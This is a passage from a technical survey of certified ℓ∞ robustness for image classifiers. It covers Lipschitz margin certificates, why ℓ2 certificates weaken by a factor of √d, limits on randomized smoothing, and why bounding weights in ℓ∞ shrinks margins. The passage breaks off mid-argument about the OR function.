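# Certified ℓ∞ robustness from Lipschitz margins and ℓ∞-distance networks

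## How a margin and a Lipschitz constant prove robustness

Certified robustness means that there is a mathematical proof that no change to a given input below a stated size can alter the class a classifier predicts. The classifier is usually a neural network that labels images. The need for such proofs became clear in the early 2010s, when researchers found that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, could make an otherwise accurate network assign a wrong label with high confidence. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image is called an adversarial example.

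Most defences against adversarial examples come without a proof of robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how new defences often withstand the known attacks, only to be weakened later by stronger or better-tuned ones. A proof covers every attack up to a stated size, including attacks that nobody has devised yet. For some networks, the proof takes almost no computation. It needs only the gap between the two highest class scores and a limit on how fast the scores can change as the input changes.

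### Measuring a perturbation

An image with d pixel values is a vector x, and a perturbation is a second vector δ that the attacker adds to it. How large δ is depends on the norm. For p ≥ 1 the ℓp norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p).

When p = 2, the ℓp norm is Euclidean length. As p grows, the entry with the largest absolute value dominates the sum, and in the limit the ℓ∞ norm equals that absolute value. The vector (0.3, −0.4, 0.1) has an ℓ2 norm of about 0.51 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.4. An ℓ2 limit restricts the combined change across the whole image, so a large change to one pixel leaves less for the others. An ℓ∞ limit of ε lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to ε at once, and an ℓ2 certificate is much weaker against such an attacker when the image is large.

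For an input that a network classifies correctly, the robust radius is the distance to the nearest input that receives a different label. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, set it to zero for misclassified inputs. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that computing the exact radius is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, the common units that output max(0, z). Researchers therefore compute a certified radius instead, a perturbation size within which a feasible computation proves that the prediction does not change. The certified radius never exceeds the robust radius but may be much smaller, so a small value can result from either a fragile prediction or a weak proof.

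Results are usually summarised as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a robustness proof at a stated ε. The measure requires correctness separately because, as Brau and colleagues point out, a certificate establishes only that a prediction is stable. If a network is confidently wrong at x, the proof shows that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

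### From a margin to a radius

A classifier with K classes computes K scores, f₁(x) to f_K(x), and predicts the class with the highest one. The function f is L-Lipschitz in the ℓp norm if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ₚ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ₚ.

The Lipschitz constant L limits how far the output can move per unit of change in the input. With L = 1, the vector of scores moves no further than the input does, with both measured in the same norm. The margin m is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class. When the prediction is right, m is positive and equals the gap between the top two scores.

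Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, gave an early form of the certificate for the ℓ2 norm. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, prove it for every p, and the argument is short. Suppose the true class y wins at x, and some perturbation δ hands the win to another class j. Let a be the amount by which y's score falls and b the amount by which j's score rises. Class y started at least m ahead, so j can only catch up if

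a + b ≥ m.

The movement in these two scores alone has an ℓp norm of (|a|^p + |b|^p)^(1/p), and movement in the remaining scores can only add to it. No way of closing the gap takes less movement than an even split, a = b = m/2. So

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ₚ ≥ (2 · (m/2)^p)^(1/p) = (2^(1/p)/2) · m.

By the Lipschitz condition the left-hand side is at most L · ‖δ‖ₚ. Any perturbation that changes the prediction must therefore have a norm of at least

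(2^(1/p)/2) · m/L,

and every smaller perturbation leaves the prediction as it was. For ℓ2 the radius is m/(√2·L). For ℓ∞ the factor 2^(1/p) tends to 1 and the radius is m/(2L). The ℓ∞ case also has a one-line reading: a perturbation of size ε moves each score by at most Lε, so the leader loses at most Lε, the challenger gains at most Lε, and the lead survives as long as 2Lε is less than m.

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, derive the same radius by treating the margin as a function of the input. They use Hölder's inequality to show that this function's Lipschitz constant is at most 2^(1−1/p) · L, then divide the margin by that bound. Zhang and colleagues (2022) note that at this distance an L-Lipschitz function's top score can fall by exactly m/2 while its runner-up rises by exactly m/2, so certifying a larger radius requires knowing something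 about the network besides L.

Suppose a network is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, takes pixel values between 0 and 1, and gives a picture of a cat the scores 2.0 for cat, 1.4 for dog and 0.3 for car. The margin is 0.6, so the certified ℓ∞ radius is 0.3. If an attacker shifts pixels by up to 0.25, the cat score stays at or above 1.75, the dog score at or below 1.65 and the car score at or below 0.55, so the prediction is still cat. At 0.35, the bound allows 1.65 for cat and 1.75 for dog, so the proof fails. An attack still may not exist, because there may be no single perturbation that lowers the cat score and raises the dog score at the full rate. A network that was 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 and gave the same scores would have a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.6/√2, or about 0.42.

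### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

Multiplying all the scores in the example by ten raises the margin to 6, but it also raises L to 10, so the radius stays at 0.3. A large margin is therefore no evidence of robustness unless L is known. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. For an ordinary ResNet-56, a 56-layer convolutional network, the margin is 10.2 at the image and falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

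The way to get a known, small L is to build the network from layers whose constants are known. If layer g has constant L_g and the next layer h has constant L_h, both in the same norm, then

‖h(g(x)) − h(g(x′))‖ ≤ L_h · ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L_h · L_g · ‖x − x′‖.

The Lipschitz constant of a stack of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants, so a stack of 1-Lipschitz layers is 1-Lipschitz at any depth. The condition for a layer to be 1-Lipschitz depends on the norm. An affine layer Wx + b is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 when the largest singular value of W is at most 1, and in ℓ∞ when the absolute weights in each row of W sum to at most 1. ReLU, applied to each entry separately, is 1-Lipschitz in both norms. A standard Lipschitz network alternates norm-bounded affine layers with 1-Lipschitz activations. The ℓ∞-distance neuron outputs the ℓ∞ distance between its input and a learned weight vector,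 plus a bias, and is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ without any constraint on its weights.

When a network is designed to have L = 1, certifying an input takes one forward pass to compute the scores, followed by subtracting the second-highest score from the highest and, for ℓ∞, halving the difference. Zhang and colleagues (2022) report that certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images takes under two seconds for networks of ℓ∞-distance neurons and about 100,000 seconds for COLT, a method that relies on mixed-integer programming.

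Multiplying layer constants gives a nearly useless robustness bound for a network trained in the ordinary way. For one such network, Tsuzuku and colleagues found that the product in ℓ2 was 39.9 times their estimate of the true global constant. That global constant was only 1.13 times the local one near each input, and the smallest adversarial perturbation they found was 1.82 times the radius computed from the local constant. They estimated the true constants from below, using the largest gradients they could find, so 39.9 may be somewhat too high. Even so, nearly all of the looseness came from multiplying the layer constants. This is why researchers fix the constant first and then train the network to produce large margins under it.

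The proof behind every such certificate assumes exact real arithmetic, but the program that issues the certificate uses floating-point arithmetic and may compute L only approximately. Brau and colleagues cite a demonstration against the reference code of GloRo, an ℓ2 method. The code certified 98.42% of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. A common source of error is the power method, which estimates the largest singular value of a matrix by approaching it from below. Underestimating L makes every certified radius too large. The row sums that bound the Lipschitz constant of an affine layer in ℓ∞ need no such iteration, but they are still subject to rounding error.

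### Other ways to test or prove robustness

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that starts from a random point in the allowed region and repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the network's loss, clipping each result back into the region. If PGD fails on an input, that doesn't prove the network is robust there, because a better attack may still succeed. Accuracy under PGD is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

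Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit, layer by layer. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) illustrates it with y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies in [−2, 2], so the ReLU output lies in [0, 2] and y also lies in [0, 2], which proves that y is never negative. IBP takes little compute, but its bounds are loose because it ignores how units depend on one another.

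CROWN-IBP keeps these interval bounds for the intermediate layers and tightens the bounds on the final outputs by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. Researchers use both methods in training as well as certification, so that training produces a network with tight bounds.

Given enough time, complete verification settles whether a prediction is robust at a given ε. The usual approach is branch and bound. Where a ReLU's input could be positive or negative within the allowed region, the verifier splits the problem into one case for each sign, so that the unit is linear in each case (*Beta-CROWN*, 2021). The verifier computes bounds for each case, splits again where the bounds are inconclusive, and stops when it has proved every case or found a counterexample. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so verifiers run under time limits. α,β-CROWN, a tool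 of this type, placed first of seven in the 2025 competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs an existing classifier on each copy, and returns the class predicted most often. It certifies a larger ℓ2 radius when more of the predictions agree. The guarantee holds only with high probability, certifying one image can take 100,000 noisy copies, and the ℓ∞ radius the method can certify shrinks as the number of pixels grows.

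The true share of robust predictions lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Mao and colleagues measured both on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. A network trained with IBP classified 67.49% of the unaltered test images correctly and 56.10% under attack, and a complete verifier certified 55.99%, so the two bounds differ by only about a tenth of a point. A network trained on PGD examples scored 88.67% on unaltered images and 72.41% under attack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, and they recorded the network's certified accuracy as roughly zero. The PGD-trained network may well be more robust than the IBP-trained one, but there is no proof.

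### The usual test settings

Most papers on certified ℓ∞ robustness use the same few datasets and values of ε, and report clean accuracy (on unaltered images), accuracy under PGD, and certified accuracy for each. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. An ordinary digital image has 256 brightness levels per colour channel, so a change of 1/255 is one level and 8/255 is eight. MNIST allows much larger perturbations because nearly all its pixels are black or white. The last column gives 2ε, the margin that a 1-Lipschitz ℓ∞ network must exceed to certify an image.

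| Dataset | Content | ε | Margin to exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 10 classes | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs, 10 classes | 2/255 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs, 10 classes | 8/255 | 0.063 |
| TinyImageNet | Colour photographs, 200 classes | 1/255 | 0.008 |
| ImageNet at 64×64 pixels | Colour photographs, 1,000 classes | 1/255 | 0.008 |

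## Why an ℓ2 certificate is weak against ℓ∞ perturbations

Most Lipschitz networks come with certificates in the ℓ2 norm. Such a certificate covers a ball around the image, but an ℓ∞ attacker may pick any point in a cube centred on the same image. To rule out every attack, the ball must contain the whole cube, and in thousands of dimensions the corners of a cube lie far from its centre even when its sides are short.

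### The √d conversion

Suppose the attacker may change each of d pixel values by up to ε. Then

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) ≤ √(d · ε²) = ε√d.

The two sides are equal at the corners of the cube, where every entry of δ is +ε or −ε. A ball of radius R contains the cube exactly when ε√d ≤ R, so an ℓ2 certificate of R proves ℓ∞ robustness up to R/√d. The radius alone cannot prove more, because the decision boundary might lie just outside the ball in the direction of a corner.

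A colour image has three values per pixel, so a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072. The table gives the ℓ2 radius required for each of the usual ℓ∞ settings.

| Dataset | d | √d | ℓ∞ perturbation ε | ℓ2 radius required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 2/255 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| TinyImageNet | 12,288 | 110.9 | 1/255 | 0.43 |

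Papers on ℓ2 networks usually report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. Dividing by 55.4 gives ℓ∞ radii of about 0.65/255, 1.30/255 and 1.95/255. The first is less than one brightness level. An ℓ2 certificate of 36/255 covers changing a single value by 36 levels, or 1,296 of the 3,072 values by one level each, but not all of them by one level.

TinyImageNet images are twice as wide and high, which doubles √d, so an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 converts to an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.32/255. MNIST images have fewer pixels, but their usual perturbations are much larger. The ℓ2 radius of 1.58 common in work on MNIST converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.056, a little over half the smaller ℓ∞ setting.

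For a classifier with several classes, converting the ℓ2 radius to ℓ∞ certifies a larger radius than converting the Lipschitz constant. A 1-Lipschitz ℓ2 network with margin m has an ℓ2 radius of m/√2, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius of m/(√2·√d). The network is also at most √d-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, but applying the ℓ∞ formula from the previous section to that constant gives m/(2√d), which is smaller by a factor of √2. The difference arises because the formula uses only a bound on each score's change, which is weaker than the network's bound on the ℓ2 norm of all the changes together.

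### When the factor is tight

How much of the √d loss is real depends on the function. Take a two-class classifier that computes a single linear score g(x) = w·x + b and predicts according to its sign. The most damaging ℓ∞ perturbation moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, which changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. The exact distances from x to the decision boundary are therefore

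|g(x)|/‖w‖₂ in ℓ2 and |g(x)|/‖w‖₁ in ℓ∞.

If k weights are nonzero and have the same absolute value, the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is √k, which is 1 for a single nonzero weight and √d when all d weights are nonzero. The next table shows the effect for a CIFAR-10 image with a score of 0.5 and weights scaled so that ‖w‖₂ = 1. The ℓ2 radius is 0.5 in every row, so converting it always gives an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3/255.

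| Weights | ‖w‖₁ | True ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 equal in size | 55.4 | 2.3/255 |
| Drawn at random from a normal distribution | about 44 | about 2.9/255 |
| 100 equal, the rest zero | 10 | 12.8/255 |
| One nonzero | 1 | 127.5/255 |

Dividing an ℓ2 radius by √d, where d is the input dimension, gives the exact ℓ∞ radius for a linear function whose weights have equal magnitude, but a far too pessimistic one when the weights are very sparse. Random weights are close to the equal-magnitude case, so even ordinary functions can lose nearly the full factor of √d.

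In a neural network, the gradient of the margin takes the place of w near a given image. If the gradient is spread over most of the pixels, the converted radius is roughly as good as a first-order analysis allows. If the gradient is concentrated on a few pixels, the true ℓ∞ radius may be much larger. Proving that requires a bound on the gradient's ℓ1 norm throughout the region, which an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant doesn't provide.

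The layers of the strongest ℓ2 networks do not prevent the bad case. Most of these networks use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the ℓ2 norm of every vector but can increase the ℓ∞ norm. For example, if all the entries in one row equal 1/√d, a perturbation of ε in every input becomes a perturbation of ε√d in one output, so the ℓ∞ norm grows by the full factor of √d.

The two Lipschitz conditions are not symmetric. If a function g with a single output is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, then

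|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ‖x − x′‖₂,

so it is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 as well. The converse fails. The function (x₁ + … + x_d)/√d is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, but raising every input by ε raises its output by ε√d. The restriction to a single output matters too. The map that copies x₁ into two outputs is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, but its ℓ2 constant is √2.

An ℓ∞ certificate of radius r is always an ℓ2 certificate of radius r, because the ℓ2 ball of that radius fits inside the ℓ∞ cube. The converted certificate is of little use on the usual ℓ2 tests, since a proof at 8/255 in ℓ∞ gives only 8/255 in ℓ2, less than a quarter of the usual test radius of 36/255. A network that must certify a large cube needs a constraint in ℓ∞ itself, although the most obvious way to impose one has its own problems.

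### How ℓ2 networks perform against ℓ∞ attacks

A weak converted certificate does not show whether the network itself is fragile. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, tested this on BRONet, a convolutional network with orthogonal layers. On CIFAR-10, the larger version, BRONet-L, classified 81.6% of unaltered images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 70.6%, 57.2% and 42.5% at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. Against ℓ∞ perturbations from AutoAttack, an ensemble of strong attacks, its accuracy was 68.8% at a radius of 2/255 and 21.0% at 8/255.

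At 2/255 the network is much more robust than its converted certificate proves. The ℓ2 certificate at 108/255 guarantees 42.5% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 1.95/255, about 26 points below the accuracy under attack. Most of that gap probably doesn't come from the change of norm. For the smaller BRONet-M, Lai and colleagues report 62.6% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of size 108/255 and 40.4% certified accuracy at the same radius, a gap of 22 points without any conversion.

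BRONet-L does slightly better under attack at 2/255 than SABR and STAPS, two methods that train networks specifically for ℓ∞ certificates. Lai and colleagues list 65.8% for SABR and 65.9% for STAPS, both from earlier papers. But SABR and STAPS come with robustness proofs for 62.6% and 62.7% of the images.

At 8/255, the low certified accuracy is due to the network as well as the proof. BRONet-L is robust on at most 21.0% of the images, so even a perfect certificate for it could not reach the 35.3% that IBP training certifies at this perturbation size. The IBP network's robustness comes with a clean accuracy of only 48.9%.

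The converted certificate is even weaker at 8/255, which requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Lai and colleagues plotted the margins of networks trained with three different losses and found no training image with a margin above 2.0, even when they gave more weight to a loss term that rewards large margins. For a 1-Lipschitz network, a margin of 2.0 gives an ℓ2 radius of 1.41, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 6.5/255 on CIFAR-sized images. If a network's margins never exceed 2.0, conversion therefore can't certify any image at 8/255.

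They attribute the ceiling to limited capacity. A small Lipschitz constant lowers the network's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels. They prove a lower bound on the average margin loss over the training set, and the bound rises as the complexity falls. A Lipschitz network therefore cannot give every image a large margin. Their loss stops rewarding larger margins on images that already have a comfortable one, which leaves more capacity for the other images.

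Larger networks have since raised ℓ2 certified accuracy. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained 1-Lipschitz networks with up to two billion parameters by updating the weights directly on the set of orthogonal matrices, and replaced convolutions with simple shifts of features between neighbouring positions. They treat only the ℓ2 norm and report no ℓ∞ results, certified or under attack, so LipNeXt's ℓ∞ robustness can only be estimated by converting its ℓ2 certificates.

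Hu and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network has 512 million parameters and was trained with additional images from a diffusion model. It reaches 92.7% clean accuracy, with certified accuracies of 68.6% at an ℓ2 radius of 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. Covering ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 110.9/255, where linear extrapolation from those two figures gives a certified accuracy of about 55%. That is within eight points of STAPS, though the network had no ℓ∞ training and has far higher clean accuracy. The additional images account for a good part of this result, since the best certified accuracy reported without them is 45.9% at 108/255. Even so, the √d loss no longer rules out useful ℓ∞ certificates at 2/255 on images this small.

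An ℓ2 certificate is less likely to suffice for larger perturbations or larger images. On CIFAR-10, certifying an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius about four times the largest one in LipNeXt's results. On TinyImageNet, LipNeXt certifies 18.0% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.97/255, just short of the usual setting. On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt network certifies 22.4% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1. This converts to 0.66/255 at the common resolution of 224×224 pixels, where √d is about 388.

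### The same limit on randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing places no constraint on the network's weights, so it might seem to avoid the problem. Let p(x) be the probability that the base classifier returns a given class when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value of x. If p(x) is above 1/2, the certified ℓ2 radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p(x)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Brau and colleagues point out that this is a Lipschitz certificate in another form. Whatever the base classifier, the function Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz in ℓ2. It equals zero where p(x) = 1/2, so dividing its value by its Lipschitz constant gives the radius. Since the bound is in ℓ2, the ℓ∞ radius is again R/√d.

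Gaussian noise has spherical contours, and noise of another shape might seem better suited to a cube. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved that no choice of noise improves the dependence on d, as long as the certificate uses only the probability p. Their theorem even allows a different noise distribution at every input. It places two requirements on the noise:

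- **Robustness:** if any base classifier returns a class with probability at least 1/2 + s at x, it still returns that class with probability at least 1/2 at every input within distance ε of x.
- **Accuracy:** for any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some base classifier has output probabilities that differ by at least t between them.

When s/t is below a certain constant, the certified radius satisfies

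ε ≤ K · (s/t)^(1/4) / C₂,

where K is another constant and C₂ depends only on the norm. C₂ is the smallest number C such that, for every finite list of vectors v₁, …, v_n, the average of ‖±v₁ ± … ± v_n‖ over random signs is at least

(1/C) · √(‖v₁‖² + … + ‖v_n‖²).

To see why C is large for ℓ∞, let v_i have a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, for i from 1 to d. Every signed sum has entries of ±1, so its ℓ∞ norm is 1, while the square root equals √d. C must therefore be at least √d, and the certified radius shrinks at least as fast as d^(−1/2). In ℓ2 the signed sums also have norm √d, and C₂ does not grow with d.

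Gaussian noise already achieves the d^(−1/2) rate. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, noise with spherical contours certified more images in ℓ∞ than noise with cubical ones. They also describe two concurrent results from 2020. Blum and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, noise that can certify robustness in any ℓp norm with p above 2 must be large in each component. This is indirect evidence, since it does not rule out a classifier that stays accurate under such noise. Kumar and colleagues proved that, for certain classes of noise distribution, the ℓ∞ radius that can be certified shrinks as the dimension grows.

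Smoothed classifiers have nevertheless certified roughly 24 to 25% of CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 by conversion from ℓ2. Salman and colleagues reached this range in 2019 by training the base classifier on adversarial examples. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes how the radius shrinks as d grows but leaves its constants unspecified, so it sets no limit on accuracy at d = 3,072.

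Converting an ℓ2 certificate into an ℓ∞ one requires more noise for larger images. With 100,000 noisy copies per image and the failure probability of 0.001 that Yang and colleagues allow, p can be shown to exceed only about 0.99993, even if every copy receives the same label. The largest radius that can be certified is therefore about 3.81σ. For CIFAR-10, an ε of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, so σ must be at least 0.46, or about 116 brightness levels out of 255. A classifier can still recognise some CIFAR-10 images through that much noise. At 224×224 pixels, the same ε requires an ℓ2 radius of 12.2 and σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

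Whether the d^(−1/2) rate applies to real images depends on the accuracy requirement. Yang and colleagues call this requirement very mild, but in ℓ∞ it covers even two images that differ in a single pixel value, which a classifier of photographs rarely has to tell apart. If the only classes were all-black and all-white images, their ℓ2 distance would be √d, so σ could grow in proportion to √d without making the classifier confuse them, and the certified ℓ∞ radius would stay the same at any resolution. Photographs of cats and dogs are much harder to separate, but they also differ in many pixels, so the theorem may overstate how fast the radius must shrink for them.

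Yang and colleagues mention two other ways around the limit. First, a certificate could use more information about the base classifier than p. One existing algorithm does this, but they say it is about 100 times slower than methods that use only p. Second, the theorem concerns two classes, so a certificate that made better use of several might avoid the limit, though current ones consider only the top two.

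*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) aims to speed up smoothing and includes ℓ∞ results, but they are not reliable as certificates. Instead of running the network on thousands of noisy copies of the image, the method approximates the network near the image by a linear function and uses it to estimate how noise would spread the class scores. It then replaces the estimated distribution of scores with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, and samples from that to estimate p. The paper plots certified ℓ∞ accuracy for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the method of Yang and colleagues to convert p to a radius, but gives no number at 8/255.

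The confidence bound in this procedure accounts for random sampling but not for the error of the earlier approximations, which appears to be very large. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, Lin and colleagues report that ordinary sampling with σ = 0.5 certifies 4.8% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, while their method certifies 83.4%. At radius zero, the figures are 8.4% and 85.4%. Both procedures are meant to estimate the same probabilities for the same kind of network, and ordinary sampling measures them directly. The approximate p must therefore be far above the true one for most images, so a radius computed from it is not a valid certificate in either norm.

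## Why bounding the weights in ℓ∞ is not enough

The direct way to avoid the √d loss is to keep ordinary affine layers and constrain their weights in ℓ∞ instead of ℓ2, so that the absolute weights in each row sum to at most 1. A network of these layers with ReLU between them is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, so its certified radius is half its margin, regardless of image size. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) imposes the constraint by projecting each weight matrix onto the allowed set. If the absolute weights in a row sum to more than 1, the projection subtracts the same amount from each of them and sets any that would become negative to zero.

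The certificate is sound, but the margins are small. Apart from signs and the bias, a constrained unit can only take a weighted average of its inputs. If it weights d inputs equally, each weight is at most 1/d, so raising one input from 0 to 1 changes the output by at most 1/d. An ℓ2 constraint allows equal weights of 1/√d. Bounding the rows in ℓ∞ removes the dimension from the certificate, but the margin can still shrink as the dimension grows.

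### Early evidence

Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with a median certified ℓ2 radius of 1.02, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.036. Kolter and Wong had used the same architecture and settings to prove robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of images. Tsuzuku and colleagues' result is often cited against standard Lipschitz networks, and Zhang and colleagues (2022) use it as evidence that such networks have vanishing ℓ∞ radii. But Tsuzuku and colleagues bounded their layers in ℓ2, so their result does not test bounding the weights in ℓ∞, and the shortfall may come from the √d conversion.

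Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, trained a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units on MNIST and penalised the product of its layers' ℓ∞ Lipschitz constants. A moderate penalty enlarged the certified region. A stronger one reduced clean accuracy and eventually stopped improving the certificates. The same happened on the training images, so the network was underfitting. Deeper networks were difficult to optimise with the ℓ∞ penalty.

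The images themselves allow much larger radii. Huster and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image of another class, and for 95% of images it was at least 0.98 on MNIST and 0.392 on CIFAR-10. They proved that a Lipschitz function built from distances to the nearest examples can certify half that distance, which is 0.49 on MNIST and 0.196 (50/255) on CIFAR-10. This shows that a small Lipschitz constant does not by itself prevent large margins on the training data, although such a function memorises its examples and would probably generalise poorly.

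The difficulty for ReLU networks already appears with the absolute value of a single number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first layer multiplies x by 1 and by −1, so each row has an absolute sum of 1. The second layer adds the two results with weights (1, 1), which have an absolute sum of 2. The product of the layer constants is therefore 2, although |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. To satisfy the constraint, the network has to compute |x|/2, which halves every margin.

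Huster and colleagues proved that no other ReLU network does better under a layerwise ℓ∞ bound. They track the slope of the output along a straight line through the input space and add the sizes of all its changes to the absolute slopes at the two ends. This total is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 for x and 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 for |x|. ReLU never increases the total. The total for an affine unit is at most the sum of its inputs' totals, each multiplied by the corresponding absolute weight. A network whose layer constants multiply to k therefore has a total of at most 2k, so k must be at least 2 for the network to compute |x|.

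The loss grows with each corner. A zigzag with slopes of ±1 and n corners has a total of 2n + 2, so a network that computes it needs a layerwise bound of at least n + 1. Scaling that network down to a bound of 1 divides its margins by at least n + 1.

### GroupSort and the gradient explanation

Anil and colleagues attributed the problem to the activation function. As backpropagation carries the output's gradient back through a 1-Lipschitz network, no layer can increase the gradient's norm. A function such as |x| has a gradient of norm 1 almost everywhere, so to represent it, every layer must preserve the norm exactly. ReLU blocks the gradient wherever a unit is inactive. All the units that affect the output must therefore stay active, but then the network is linear.

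They proved that if a network with ℓ2-bounded weights and any monotonic 1-Lipschitz activation applied to each entry separately has gradient norm 1 almost everywhere, the function it computes is linear. In their experiments, norm-constrained ReLU networks kept most of their units active and lost much of their ability to compute nonlinear functions.

Their remedy was GroupSort, an activation that divides a layer's outputs into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the entries, so it preserves every ℓp norm of the gradient. The version with groups of two, MaxMin, replaces each pair (a, b) with its maximum and minimum. Given x and −x, it returns |x| as the maximum, so a network can compute |x| without any row of weights having an absolute sum above 1. Anil and colleagues proved that large enough GroupSort networks with bounded weights can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function.

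The ℓ∞ results on MNIST were much weaker than that theorem might suggest. Zhang and colleagues (2021) read the figures at ε = 0.3 off graphs in the GroupSort paper, and the 2022 paper also gives figures at ε = 0.1. All of these figures are approximate.

| ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.0% | 84.0% | 79.0% |
| 0.3 | 97.0% | 34.0% | 2.0% |

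IBP training certifies 97.25% of images at ε = 0.1 and 91.79% at ε = 0.3. The GroupSort network was much smaller than the IBP network, using 2.9 million operations per image compared with 114 million. But size probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because COLT certified 85.7% at ε = 0.3 with a network that uses 4.9 million operations.

At ε = 0.3 both the certificate and the network are weak. The attack succeeds often enough that at most 34% of the images can be robust, so even a perfect certificate would certify far fewer images than IBP does.

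The certified accuracies may also be too high. Anil and colleagues print the robustness condition as a margin above Kε/2, where K is the Lipschitz constant, but the correct ℓ∞ condition is a margin above 2Kε. If their experiments used the printed condition, the true certified accuracies are even lower than reported.

### The limit for OR

Zhang and colleagues (2022) found a more basic obstacle by studying classifiers of Boolean inputs, in which every entry is 0 or 1. Any two different Boolean inputs are exactly 1 apart in ℓ∞. Given a set of these inputs with two labels, let each class's score be the negative of the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest example of that class. These scores are 1-Lipschitz, and on every example the correct class scores 0 and the other −1, so the margin is 1 and the certified radius is 1/2. No classifier can achieve a larger radius on every example, because the midpoint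 between two examples with different labels is 1/2 away from each.

Standard Lipschitz networks fall far short of this on the logical OR, which is 1 if any input is 1. Consider a dataset of d + 1 examples. The all-zero vector has label 0, and each of the d vectors with a single 1 has label 1.

The maximum of the inputs is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ and solves the task perfectly, since it is 0 on the all-zero vector and 1 on all the others. With max(x) as the score for class 1 and 1 − max(x) as the score for class 0, every example has a margin of 1 and a radius of 1/2.

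The mean of the inputs also separates the classes, but only narrowly, since it is 0 on the all-zero vector and 1/d on the others. Placing the threshold halfway, with scores of mean(x) − 1/(2d) for class 1 and its negative for class 0, gives every example a margin of 1/d and a certified radius of 1/(2d). This radius is tight, because raising every input of the all-zero vector by slightly more than 1/(2d) moves the mean past the threshold and changes the prediction.

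Unequal weights do not help. When input i goes from 0 to 1, the output of a single affine unit changes by |wᵢ|, where wᵢ is its weight on that input. The absolute weights sum to at most 1, so at least one of these d changes is no larger than 1/d.

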